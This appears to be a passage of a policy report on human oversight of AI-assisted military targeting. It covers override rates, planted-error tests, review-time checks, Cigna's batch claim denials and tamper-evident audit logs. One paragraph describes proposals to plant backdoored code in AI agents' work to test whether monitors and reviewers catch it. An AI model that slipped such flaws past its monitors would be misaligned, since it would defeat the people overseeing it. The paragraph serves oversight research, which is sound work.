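Armed forces have sometimes shared this worry. An early version of Brimstone, a British missile, searched for targets by itself within an area its operator had marked. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person choose the target with a laser. The United States successfully tested a small munition that could loiter and hunt for vehicles, but never fielded it. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, as saying that Pentagon leaders feared it would hit the wrong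 things, especially over larger areas or on longer missions.

In an earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini set out five levels of human control, which would vary with the task. By default a person would choose every target, though software could suggest alternatives. States could agree on exceptions in which a person only approves or vetoes the machine's choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out weapons that choose targets with no further human involvement, unless the limits on area and time were so tight that the choice was really the operator's. This brings them closer to Brennan Deveraux, whose checklist also limits area and time. Their limits would be much tighter than his, since he imagines weapons that hunt for rocket launchers deep in enemy territory after losing contact with their operators.

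*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes a position between them. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to make meaningful human control its policy for all AI used in targeting, including software that only nominates targets. He defines control as meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" what the system does, which excludes someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on. But he accepts that people can also exercise control by designing and testing a system or by supervising its general behaviour, and he does not insist that they be able to intervene at the last moment. In his view, less involvement at one stage requires more at another.

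This trade-off has a limit because testing, like the Israeli army's sample of Lavender's names, can show how often software is wrong but not which recommendation is wrong. Somebody has to look at the file to find that out.

A human check just before a strike can also reduce civilian harm in a lawful attack. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous drone following a group of fighters out of a crowded street. The drone fires as soon as the expected harm to civilians is legally acceptable, and kills several bystanders. A person watching might have waited one more block, when no civilians would have been nearby.

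### Three cases

The same four questions give different answers for a rocket, a building and a man:

| | Incoming rocket over open sea | Fixed site studied for weeks | Person newly marked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people check? | The firing rules, the defended zone and known flight paths | The site's use, its military value and the likely harm to civilians | A sample of the model's earlier results |
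| Who checked it? | Engineers, commanders and the ship's crew | Analysts, lawyers and a targeting board | The people who tested the model |
| How recently? | Hours earlier for the flight paths, longer for the rules | Weeks ago, with or without a recent update | Before the model marked this person |
| What could have changed? | An aircraft may have strayed into the zone | The military may have left and civilians moved in | Someone else may have the phone, or a family may have come home |

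The work done in advance covers a particular rocket only through a rule about speed, course and location. That can be enough, because very little else flies fast and straight at a ship over empty sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a veto as sufficient control for defences that attack only objects. Deveraux argues that the important human decisions in missile defence come before anyone switches the system on, and that later oversight may achieve little. Location matters as much as speed. A similar rule was much less safe in 2003, when the Patriot shootdowns happened during an air campaign and friendly aircraft were using the same sky.

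The fixed site is the best case for Merel Ekelhof's argument, since dozens of people may have worked on it. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that the final approver need only confirm that no change has made the attack unlawful. That confirmation is still essential. In Ekelhof's example, insurgents use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later they may have left and local people may have started to return.

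Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that civilians move into a building after analysts last looked at it. The chance that they have done so is about 7% after a week, 19% after three weeks and 50% after ten. Better analysis at the start would not reduce these figures, but a new look would. A commander can therefore reasonably approve the strike in ten seconds if an analyst studied fresh images that morning, but not if the latest images are three weeks old. (Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, among other failures, for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the 2026 war on Iran.)

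The update has to include a new look at the site, because checking only the file may miss people living there, as the Israeli revalidation of two Gaza homes did in 2019. The location also has to be correct, and in the Belgrade embassy bombing it was wrong.

For the newly marked person, the officer has no earlier human work to rely on. She is the first person to consider him as a target and may be the only one. If she approves in seconds, her approval is nominal, even if the model is usually right. Giving her more choice would not solve this. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, software could offer ten names and let her pick five, but without the evidence behind them she would know no more than before.

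Writers who are untroubled by the rocket case offer little support for a quick approval here. Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid autonomous weapons from attacking people, and Davidovic mentions killer robots with facial recognition as a possible example of where AI should not be used at all. The officer's approval would be defensible if an analyst had already examined the man's file and someone had just confirmed who was carrying the phone.

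The dispute is therefore about whether earlier human work covered this particular target and is still current. A general rule can replace that work only if it fits almost nothing except the intended kind of target, as with the rocket. The final approver also needs to know what the others did. A commander who can't tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or an analyst, as reportedly happened in Israel, doesn't know whether she is completing two days of work or doing the only check, so she can't know whether ten seconds is enough.

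### If slower review also costs lives

The strongest objection to longer checks is that people may die while an officer reads. A rocket crew may fire again, or soldiers may wait under fire for an air strike. Longer review saves lives overall if:

wrong strikes prevented × deaths per wrong strike > right strikes lost × net lives saved per right strike

The net figure is the number of people the target would have gone on to kill, minus the number of bystanders the strike would have killed. A correct strike counts as lost only if the delay lets the target escape permanently, since a unit can often attack the target the next day.

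In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 targets on a list are wrong. Longer review catches 50 more of them than quick review does. Each wrong strike would have killed three people, so longer review saves 150 lives. But the delay also lets 90 of the 900 correct targets escape. Quick review breaks even if each of those 90 strikes would have saved about 1.7 lives. If each strike would also have killed one bystander, the escaped targets would have to go on to kill an average of 2.7 people for quick review to break even.

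A commander who organises rocket attacks might well pass that threshold. It is much less clear that a junior militant asleep at home would. With an incoming rocket, a long review would lose every interception, so speed wins easily unless the sky is full of other aircraft. (The legal duty to verify a target does not depend on the result of this calculation.)

An armed force could measure part of this in an exercise by planting errors among a set of recommendations and randomly assigning the same recommendations to quick or longer review. That would show how many more wrong targets reviewers catch with the extra minutes. To measure the rest, it would need records from real operations of how many targets moved during the review, how many of those it found again, and what the ones it lost did next. It would also have to investigate who died in a random sample of strikes. Neither Deveraux nor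 Davidovic gives such figures.

Extra time might also achieve less than its supporters expect. An experienced targeting professional told Ekelhof that more time has not always brought greater success, though nearly any American or NATO planner would welcome it. But an armed force that counts the targets it missed and rarely the civilians it killed, as officers said the Israeli military does, will tend to overestimate what it loses by waiting.

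## Can review time and override rates show whether control is real?

Review times and override rates can show that approval is nominal, but they can't prove that control is real. If a machine is wrong in one case out of ten and its reviewers reject one recommendation in fifty, they must be approving most of its mistakes. If officers approve targets in less time than the required checks take, they must be skipping some checks. Longer reviews and higher override rates are harder to interpret, because people can sit in front of a screen without reading it or reject recommendations at random. To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, an armed force has to test them on cases where it knows the answer.

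Policy proposals often don't explain how to check the quality of human review. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways (2026) want the Pentagon to require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, and to keep logs, but they do not say how to tell a careful review from a careless one.

### What an override rate can prove

The override rate depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong. As in the earlier test, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and *f* is the share of right ones they reject. Rejected errors make up *e* × *c* of all recommendations, and wrongly rejected targets make up (1 − *e*) × *f*. The override rate, *o*, is the sum:

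*o* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer rejects 1% of the right ones. She overrides 9.9% of all recommendations if she catches 90% of the errors, but only 1.9% if she catches 10%.

An outsider may know *o* without knowing *c* or *f*. But the rejected errors can't outnumber all the rejections, so *e* × *c* can't be larger than *o*. This gives an upper limit:

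*c* ≤ *o* ÷ *e*

If the machine's error rate is 10% and the override rate is 2%, reviewers catch at most 20% of the errors, and they catch that many only if they never reject a correct recommendation. If they reject 1% of the correct recommendations, they catch 11% of the errors.

The limit can't show that reviewers did well. If 90% of the same machine's recommendations were right and reviewers overrode 10%, they might have caught every error or rejected recommendations at random. They could even have rejected only correct recommendations, so the override rate would have to exceed 90% to prove that they caught any errors.

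Without an independent estimate of *e*, the override rate alone proves nothing. The same rate of 2% can fit excellent or very poor checking:

| Machine's error rate | Most errors the reviewers can have caught if they override 2% |
|---|---|
| 1% | All |
| 2% | All |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |

The estimate of the machine's error rate has to come from a source other than the overrides, because a reviewer who caught no errors would make the machine look perfect. It also has to cover the same kind of target and the same rating threshold as the decisions under review. The Israeli army's 10% estimate for Lavender no longer met the threshold condition once officers lowered the threshold.

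*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, suggests comparing the operator's override rate with the machine's error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This is a good rule once there are enough cases. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, there is a 60% chance that a batch of 50 contains no errors, so a careful officer could easily approve them all. The chance falls to 5% for a batch of 300.

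### Planting errors, as airports do

Seeded errors measure *c* directly, and recommendations known to be right measure *f*. Kahn and colleagues show how to combine the two in their aircraft experiment, where they sorted responses into wrong advice followed, wrong advice rejected, right advice followed and right advice rejected. A targeting exercise could sort approvals the same way.

Many airports already plant fake threats in live work, through a system called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she inspects the bag again with the projection removed. The system also lets screeners see threats more often, which matters because people tend to miss things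 they seldom see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. When the images were hard enough, about 100 tests per screener were enough to compare screeners roughly. A fairer basis for decisions such as compulsory retraining required an average of 214 tests per screener. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. On average, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones.

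A seeded test can therefore show who is better at the task while overstating how many real mistakes people catch. The airport's figures also don't give a reliable estimate of *f*, because the system did not separate false alarms from bags that broke a minor rule, such as the limit on liquids. A targeting test would have to measure *f* as well.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. An officer who catches 27 of 30 seeded errors scores 90%, but the 95% confidence range for her true catch rate is roughly 73% to 98%. If a team catches 270 of 300, the range narrows to about 86% to 93%. An officer who reviews 60 recommendations a day, 3% of them with seeded errors, would take about 11 working weeks to see 100 seeded errors. Ten officers would see 100 between them in six days, so a military could judge a team much sooner than an individual.

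The seeded errors must also resemble the machine's real mistakes. If a test of Lavender's reviewers had used only women wrongly marked as targets, the check for a male voice would have caught every error, even though it could not detect that another man was using a militant's phone.

Airports can plant errors in live work because a missed projection harms nobody. A missed error in a live targeting queue could end in a real strike, so planting errors in exercises is much safer. If a military planted errors in live queues for realism, its software would have to remove every planted target before it reached a commander, whatever the reviewer decided.

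A low catch rate alone does not show why officers missed the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it and whether the available interventions work. A military could separate some of these causes by giving similar groups of officers the same errors under different conditions. Suppose officers catch 20% at normal speed, 50% with unlimited time and 95% with unlimited time and the full intelligence file. In that case, slowing the queue would help, but giving officers the full file would help more.

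AI companies have a similar problem with the AI agents that now do much of their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies plant flaws in the agents' work, such as code with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The report notes that American clinical laboratories must already process samples whose known results are hidden from them, alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the AI companies' human reviewers, and no armed force appears to have published one for a targeting cell.

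### Checking real decisions again

Using real cases avoids the problem of artificial errors, but somebody has to work out the right answers. In a blind re-review, a second team examines a random sample of past recommendations without knowing the machine's score or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the system to detect rubber-stamping, and requiring reviewers to record their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

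Suppose a cell handles 10,000 recommendations and rejects 200. The second team re-examines all 200 rejections and a random 300 of the 9,800 approvals. It finds that the machine was wrong in 110 of the rejected cases and 27 of the approved ones. The results give estimates of all three unknown quantities:

- The 27 errors are 9% of the sampled approvals, so the cell approved about 882 wrong recommendations in total.
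- Adding the 110 it rejected gives 992 errors, so *e* is 9.9%.
- The reviewers caught 110 of the 992, so *c* is 11%.
- They also rejected 90 of the 9,008 right recommendations, so *f* is 1%.

With only 300 approvals in the sample, the true value of *c* could be between about 8% and 16%. Even at the top of that range, the cell misses most errors.

A sample with no errors also gives only an upper limit on the likely error rate. If the second team finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to a trial in which an AI model wrote 140 briefs without a natural error, which puts the error rate below 2.1%. A targeting cell would need about 300 approvals with no errors to claim a rate below 1%. On a list of 37,000 names, as long as Lavender's, a 1% error rate would still mean 370 wrong names.

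The second team needs sources that the first reviewers did not have, or it will repeat their mistakes. Everyone who checked the Belgrade embassy target could have consulted the same faulty databases twice and found nothing wrong. The team should separately count cases where it can't decide whether a man was a militant, because the law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If the first reviewers had too little evidence to approve a strike on him, the approval was a mistake even if he later turns out to have been a militant.

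Errors found later offer another way to estimate how well review works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect was found during review, after review or in use. A targeting cell could do the same with wrong targets, but it would find few errors after strikes unless someone investigated who had died.

### How long do the checks take?

Every required check takes some minimum time, so an approval that comes faster than the checks can be done proves that someone skipped a step. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, proposes a procedure for strikes recommended by AI. The operator states the recommendation, the model's confidence, which model it is and where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item. A legal officer then asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on the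 available evidence "independent of the AI".

In the article's scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to decide and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, which leaves six seconds for each of the five legal questions and its answer. If each question took ten seconds and each of the commander's four acknowledgements took three, the procedure would need at least 62 seconds. A 20-second approval in the log would then mean that the commander had not followed the procedure.

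A military could set a minimum review time by timing experienced reviewers as they complete every check in an exercise. It should apply the minimum only to approvals, because a reviewer can reject a target as soon as one check fails but has to finish them all before approving it.

An average review time can hide many fast approvals. Suppose a cell approves 90 targets in five seconds each and ten targets in 20 minutes each. Its mean is just over two minutes, about the same as that of a cell that spends two minutes on every target. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking the median review time, which would expose the first cell. But the median would miss a cell that approved 40% of its targets in five seconds each and spent two minutes on each of the rest. The share of approvals below the minimum review time is a better measure, and the full distribution is better still.

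Careful reviewers should also take longer over hard cases. An independent team could label cases as hard before the review, for example because two sources disagree, the images are old or several people use the same phone. The team could then compare the time each officer spends on hard and easy cases, since some people read faster than others. An officer who spends 20 seconds on both kinds probably isn't weighing the evidence, unless her screen doesn't show what makes the hard cases hard.

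What reviewers look up may matter more than how long they take. In the *Counting the Bandages* trial, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. The 16 wrong figures that got through came from reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. These numbers are small, and the reviewers were checking briefs rather than targets. Still, a targeting cell could use the same comparison to find out whether its officers miss the evidence or see it and misjudge it.

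### What Cigna's logs exposed

Reporters have already used logged times to expose nominal review in American health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments and flagged claims that did not match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

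Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Even without the review times, an auditor could have seen the problem from the number of claims. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. An auditor could do the same calculation for a targeting officer from the length of her shift and the number of targets she approved.

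Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for some routine screenings. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

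Muney's defence resembles the argument that the important human judgments come before the final click, since people had chosen which treatments to put on the list. But the list could not take account of an individual patient's records, which regulators expected doctors to examine. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside doctor who read the medical record found the test justified.

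The review times are strong evidence that the doctors did not read the files, but they don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The number of successful appeals wouldn't show this either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. People whom a military wrongly targets have even less chance to show that the decision was wrong.

Cigna had collected the figures to track its doctors' output, and sent the doctors monthly scorecards. A later report by the same two news organisations, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes a spreadsheet that let more than 70 doctors compare their totals. Three former medical directors said the message was that Cigna valued speed, and a manager called the spreadsheet the "productivity dashboard". A military that ranked its officers by how many targets they reviewed could cause the hurry it was trying to detect.

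### When staff learn to satisfy the measure

Officers can let a minimum review time pass without reviewing anything. ARI, which proposed the five-second minimum for lethal attacks, accepts that time is necessary for judgment but doesn't guarantee it. Logs may contain signs of such waiting, such as a cluster of approvals just after the minimum or a file that nobody opened. But officers can also open files without reading them, so the military would still have to test whether officers catch errors.

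A target for the override rate is even easier to meet. If commanders expect officers to reject 10% of recommendations, an officer can reject every tenth one. A blind re-review would expose her, because if the machine is wrong 10% of the time, only about one in ten of the recommendations she rejected would be wrong. For an officer who catches 60% of the machine's errors and rejects 5% of its correct recommendations, that share would be 57%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and calls for reviews of individual cases as well.

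Seeded errors can stop working if reviewers learn to recognise them. At the European airport, screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Screeners elsewhere have reported recognising projected threats because they looked artificial.

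Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may also be more careful when they suspect a test. A good result in an announced exercise therefore shows only what officers can do when they are trying, though a poor result is strong evidence of a problem. Unannounced tests by an outside team would give a better estimate of ordinary performance, but the team would have to keep its planted cases secret and change them often.

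These problems are a reason not to tie the measures to individual bonuses and rankings. If commanders respond to a low score by reducing the caseload or giving reviewers better evidence, officers have less reason to hide it. The military could still remove someone who repeatedly approved targets without opening the files.

### Checks that the last screen doesn't show

A commander may reject very few recommendations because her analysts have already removed most of the errors. Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Analysts catch 90 of those errors and also mistakenly reject nine correct recommendations. The commander then receives 901 recommendations, of which ten, or 1.1%, are wrong. She could catch nine of those ten errors by overriding only 1% of the recommendations she receives. Comparing her override rate with the software's original 10% error rate would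 make her look negligent.

Each stage therefore needs its own error rate. The military should also test the whole chain by planting errors at the start and counting how many survive to final approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies measure the combined performance of monitors and reviewers in the same way. The commander's quick approval matters less if the analysts catch nearly every planted error, but if they catch few and the commander approves the rest in seconds, nobody in the chain is checking properly.

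A supervisor on the loop may see too few real engagements for her override rate to be meaningful, so exercises have to supply the cases. They also have to test whether her commands work. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on governing military AI agents, proposes scoring a command by dividing the actual change in the system's behaviour by the change the operator intended. A score of 1 means the command worked fully, and a score near 0 means it had almost no effect. Large corrections, such as aborting a mission, would have to score at least 0.9 before the military could use the system.

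The second Patriot shootdown in Iraq in 2003 shows why such tests are needed. According to ARI, the army had put launchers on standby after the first shootdown so that firing would take a deliberate human step. A tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status, which automatically triggered an attack. Anyone who checked the logs only for a human command before firing would have found one, although the director had meant only to prepare the launchers.

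### Reading the measures together

An armed force needs four kinds of measure: the machine's error rate from blind re-review, the override rate in real work, the share of approvals that were too fast for the required checks, and the results of seeded tests. It should collect them for the same people and the same kind of target. Four invented cells, all using software with a 10% error rate, show why one measure is not enough:

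| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate in real work | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Approvals too fast for the checks | 2% | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| Seeded errors caught in exercises | 83% | 10% | 11% | 83% |
| Right recommendations rejected in exercises | 2% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Cell A is the only one with good evidence of real checking. Cell B has the same override rate but rejects recommendations at random. Cell C has the best review times because its officers wait out the timer. Cell D does as well as cell A in exercises, but its override rate in real work means it catches at most 20% of the machine's errors. Its officers know how to find mistakes but, for whatever reason, usually miss them on an ordinary shift.

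Even cell A approves 17 wrong targets per 1,000 recommendations, if it performs as well in real work as in exercises. Commanders have to decide whether that is acceptable for the kind of strike in question. They also have to keep measuring, because if the software's error rate doubled, the same reviewers working just as carefully would approve 34.

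## What must a targeting system record so that a strike can be audited?

An auditor needs to know what the software recommended, what the officer could see, what she looked at, what she decided and what the strike hit. A log that holds only a name, a time and the word "approved" shows that a person approved the strike, but not whether the approval was nominal. US and NATO principles both call for traceable AI, but neither set specifies what to record for each decision.

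### What belongs in the record

Software engineers keep logs mainly to find faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these logs from audit records, which must serve as evidence when people dispute what happened. It calls for one complete record of each decision instead of a separate log from each part of the system. In a targeting cell, such a record would join the model's output, the analyst's clicks and the aircraft's mission data, so investigators would not have to match them by hand.

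| What to record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, its confidence score and the threshold | How sure the software was, and whether someone had lowered the bar |
| The model's version and settings | Whether the same software gives the same answer again |
| The age and origin of each source | Whether the evidence was out of date, and whether two sources were really one |
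| What the screen showed | Whether the officer could have noticed the problem |
| Which evidence she opened, and for how long | Whether she did the required checks |
| Her choice and her reason | What she says she believed when she decided |
| Her authority | Whether she had the power to approve this kind of strike |
| The rules in force | Which checks the unit required that day |
| A link to the strike and its result | Whether the decision was right |

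No standard format seems to cover all of this. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) found more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions, but none combined the context and logic of a decision with human overrides, data quality and timing.

For each source, the system must record when the sensor collected the data and when the database received it. Otherwise a three-week-old photograph uploaded this morning looks new.

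Senior Israeli commanders could not tell from their reports which findings came from an algorithm, although an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, according to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald. The military therefore had at least some data on where findings came from but did not pass it on to the commanders. An origin label kept with each finding until approval would have shown them which ones needed a closer look.

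Saving what the screen showed takes little storage. At 200 kilobytes an image, a thousand decisions an hour around the clock would fill about 5 gigabytes a day. Drone video takes far more space, but the log needs only a pointer to it if the military keeps the original.

The record should include rejected recommendations too, since an auditor can't calculate an override rate from approvals alone. It should also show how long the queue was and who set the threshold. Otherwise, the officer who approved a mistaken strike will be the only person named in the record of it.

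### One mistaken strike

In an invented example, software recommends a disused garage as a rocket store. An aircraft bombs it on 14 May and kills nine members of a family who were sheltering there. The unit's rules require an analyst to look at an image less than 72 hours old before passing a target to the commander. A shortened log might look like this:

| No. | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:52:07 | Model 4.2 recommends the garage as a rocket store; score 0.91, threshold 0.85 |
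| 2 | 13:52:07 | Model's sources: drone image from 25 April, phone location from 12 May |
| 3 | 13:52:08 | Also on file: drone image from 07:40 today |
| 4 | 13:58:31 | Analyst's screen shows the score, a map and the April image without its date |
| 5 | 13:59:20 | Analyst's viewing time: April image 41 seconds, today's image 0 seconds |
| 6 | 13:59:44 | Analyst forwards the target; reason: "vehicles fit a rocket store" |
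| 7 | 14:03:28 | Commander approves after 18 seconds on the summary, with no source files open; reason: "military use confirmed"; authority: order 31; rules: version 6 |
| 8 | 14:20:02 | Aircraft on mission 88 drops one bomb on the garage |
| 9 | 16:45:00 | Damage assessment finds no sign of rockets |
| 10 | 17 May | Investigator links a hospital report of nine civilian deaths to this strike |

The main failure was that nobody opened that morning's image, which showed washing on a line and a cooking fire, although the rules required a recent image. The system contributed to the analyst's mistake. The model used a 19-day-old image when a newer one was on file, and the screen didn't show the date, which would have exposed the problem. The commander then wrote "military use confirmed" although nobody had confirmed it.

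Changing a few entries would point to a different cause and a different remedy:

| What the log and files show | Most likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The April image was the newest anyone had, and it did show rockets | Stale data | Require a new look before the strike |
| The model used today's image and still gave 0.91, while the reviewers' screens showed only its label | Model error | Correct or withdraw the model, and show reviewers the image |
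| Today's image was on file, but nobody opened it | Skipped check | Block approval until someone opens it, and find out why nobody did |
| The commander studied today's image for four minutes and wrote that the washing was camouflage | Informed but wrong judgement | Better training, or a second opinion |

If the log held only the score, the approval and the strike, all four cases would look the same.

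Confirming a model error takes more work, because the auditor has to rerun version 4.2 on the data it used. If it gives 0.91 again, she can study how it misread the image. If it gives 0.40, the record is probably incomplete, perhaps because someone changed a setting or the model used a source that the log left out. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the log has to keep the original output and the auditor has to repeat the test several times.

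The score may also combine the outputs of several programs. One might find vehicles in the image, another might connect a phone to the garage, and a third might turn both results into 0.91. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that people need to be able to understand each layer of such a system as well as how the layers combine. If the log keeps only the final score, an auditor can't tell from it which program failed.

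The commander who mistook the washing for camouflage was wrong, but her approval was not nominal, because she examined the evidence that should have stopped her. The record might even help her defence, since courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time, though a judge could still find her explanation unreasonable.

Investigators cannot tell from a log alone who was in the garage. Entry 10 exists only because somebody contacted the hospital. Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* lists intelligence, footage and eyewitness accounts alongside operational logs as evidence investigators may need.

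### How to stop people rewriting the log

After a strike kills nine people, the analyst, the commander and the company that made the software all have reasons to want the log changed. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets the system add entries but not change or delete them. A clerk who types the wrong address has to add a correction and leave the mistake in place.

Chained hashes reveal changes by anyone who gets around that restriction. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find another text that matches the original one. In a chained log, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint:

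fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose the analyst changes entry 5 to show four minutes on today's image. The entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 6. To hide this, she would have to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 5 onwards. A computer can do that in a fraction of a second, so the chain offers little protection against someone who controls the entire log.

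That is why an organisation outside the unit, such as an inspector general's office, should hold a copy. It could also receive the latest fingerprint every minute. If it received the fingerprint of entry 6 at 14:00:00, nobody could later change entries 1 to 6 without creating a mismatch. Only entries from the last minute or so could still be changed undetected. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the target, so the unit can send it even to an organisation that isn't allowed to read the log.

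An audit also depends on accurate clocks, especially for weapons with a human on the loop. Suppose a supervisor's console records that she pressed stop at 12:00:04, and the gun's computer records that it fired at 12:00:05. If the console's clock is two seconds slow, she pressed stop after the gun fired. An ordinary computer clock can drift by a second or so a day, so the machines have to synchronise regularly. Many use satellite signals for this, which an enemy can jam, so each device should also log when it last synchronised and how large its clock's error might be.

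These protections can show that somebody altered an entry, but they can't show that the original entry was true or restore an event the software never recorded. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines when software can safely confirm that it has recorded a decision, and whether it can recover the record after a failure. For a planned strike, the targeting system could hold the order until storage in two places had confirmed saving the record.

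### What the rules ask for

The Pentagon adopted "traceable" as one of its AI principles in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current Directive 3000.09, states that relevant staff should understand the department's AI through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". This mostly concerns how people build and document the software, so a department could document a model thoroughly without ever recording whether an officer opened a file.

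The directive also calls for protection against tampering and for data sources that staff can audit. The Pentagon's testing director must set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, which could include data on reviewers. But these rules don't cover separate software that only recommends targets. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required weapons to give operators "traceable feedback" on system status. The 2023 version requires "transparent feedback" instead, which may be clear to the operator but leave no record for an auditor.

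Having principles also doesn't guarantee that they are followed. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its guidelines, according to a congressional watchdog report described in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

The White House's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security, along with its guidance, and ordered a new policy with reporting requirements. Although it doesn't mention logs, it defines controllability as the ability to monitor "the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it. Doing this for targeting software would be hard without linking its recommendations to the results of strikes.

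Congress may extend the rules to targeting software. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If the revised directive applied its audit requirements to that software, it would close part of the gap.

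NATO's 2021 AI principles include "explainability and traceability", under which AI should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The principles don't specify what a log should contain, which leaves that decision to the alliance and its members.

In European civilian law, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that let regulators check whether they worked as intended, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For software that identifies people from a distance, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep their logs for at least six months, which may be too short for an inquiry into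 a strike.

Even these rules don't require a record of what the verifiers looked at or for how long. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* also notes that logging alone doesn't satisfy the Act's separate human oversight requirement in Article 14. The Act exempts military systems, but an army can still ask for the log the Act requires, which a company that sells face-matching software to police already has to build.

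### What is public about Maven

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's main targeting software in detail but does not mention audit logs. Palantir, which integrates Maven, documents logs of who did what and when on its commercial platform. Maven runs on Palantir's platform, so it probably keeps similar logs. There appears to be no public information on whether Maven records which evidence officers opened before approving a target, or how long they viewed it.

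Maven's design should make a complete record easier to keep. A user can select a target the AI has detected, compare aircraft or other weapons, order the strike and watch the result in one interface. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

Maven's size makes the record more important. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more, so an officer can't be expected to remember where each item came from. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, so it is worth recording who had the authority to do what. The models also change. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language features until the Pentagon moved in 2026 to make its suppliers stop using Claude, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. After such a change, the same evidence might produce a different recommendation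 on a screen that looks the same.

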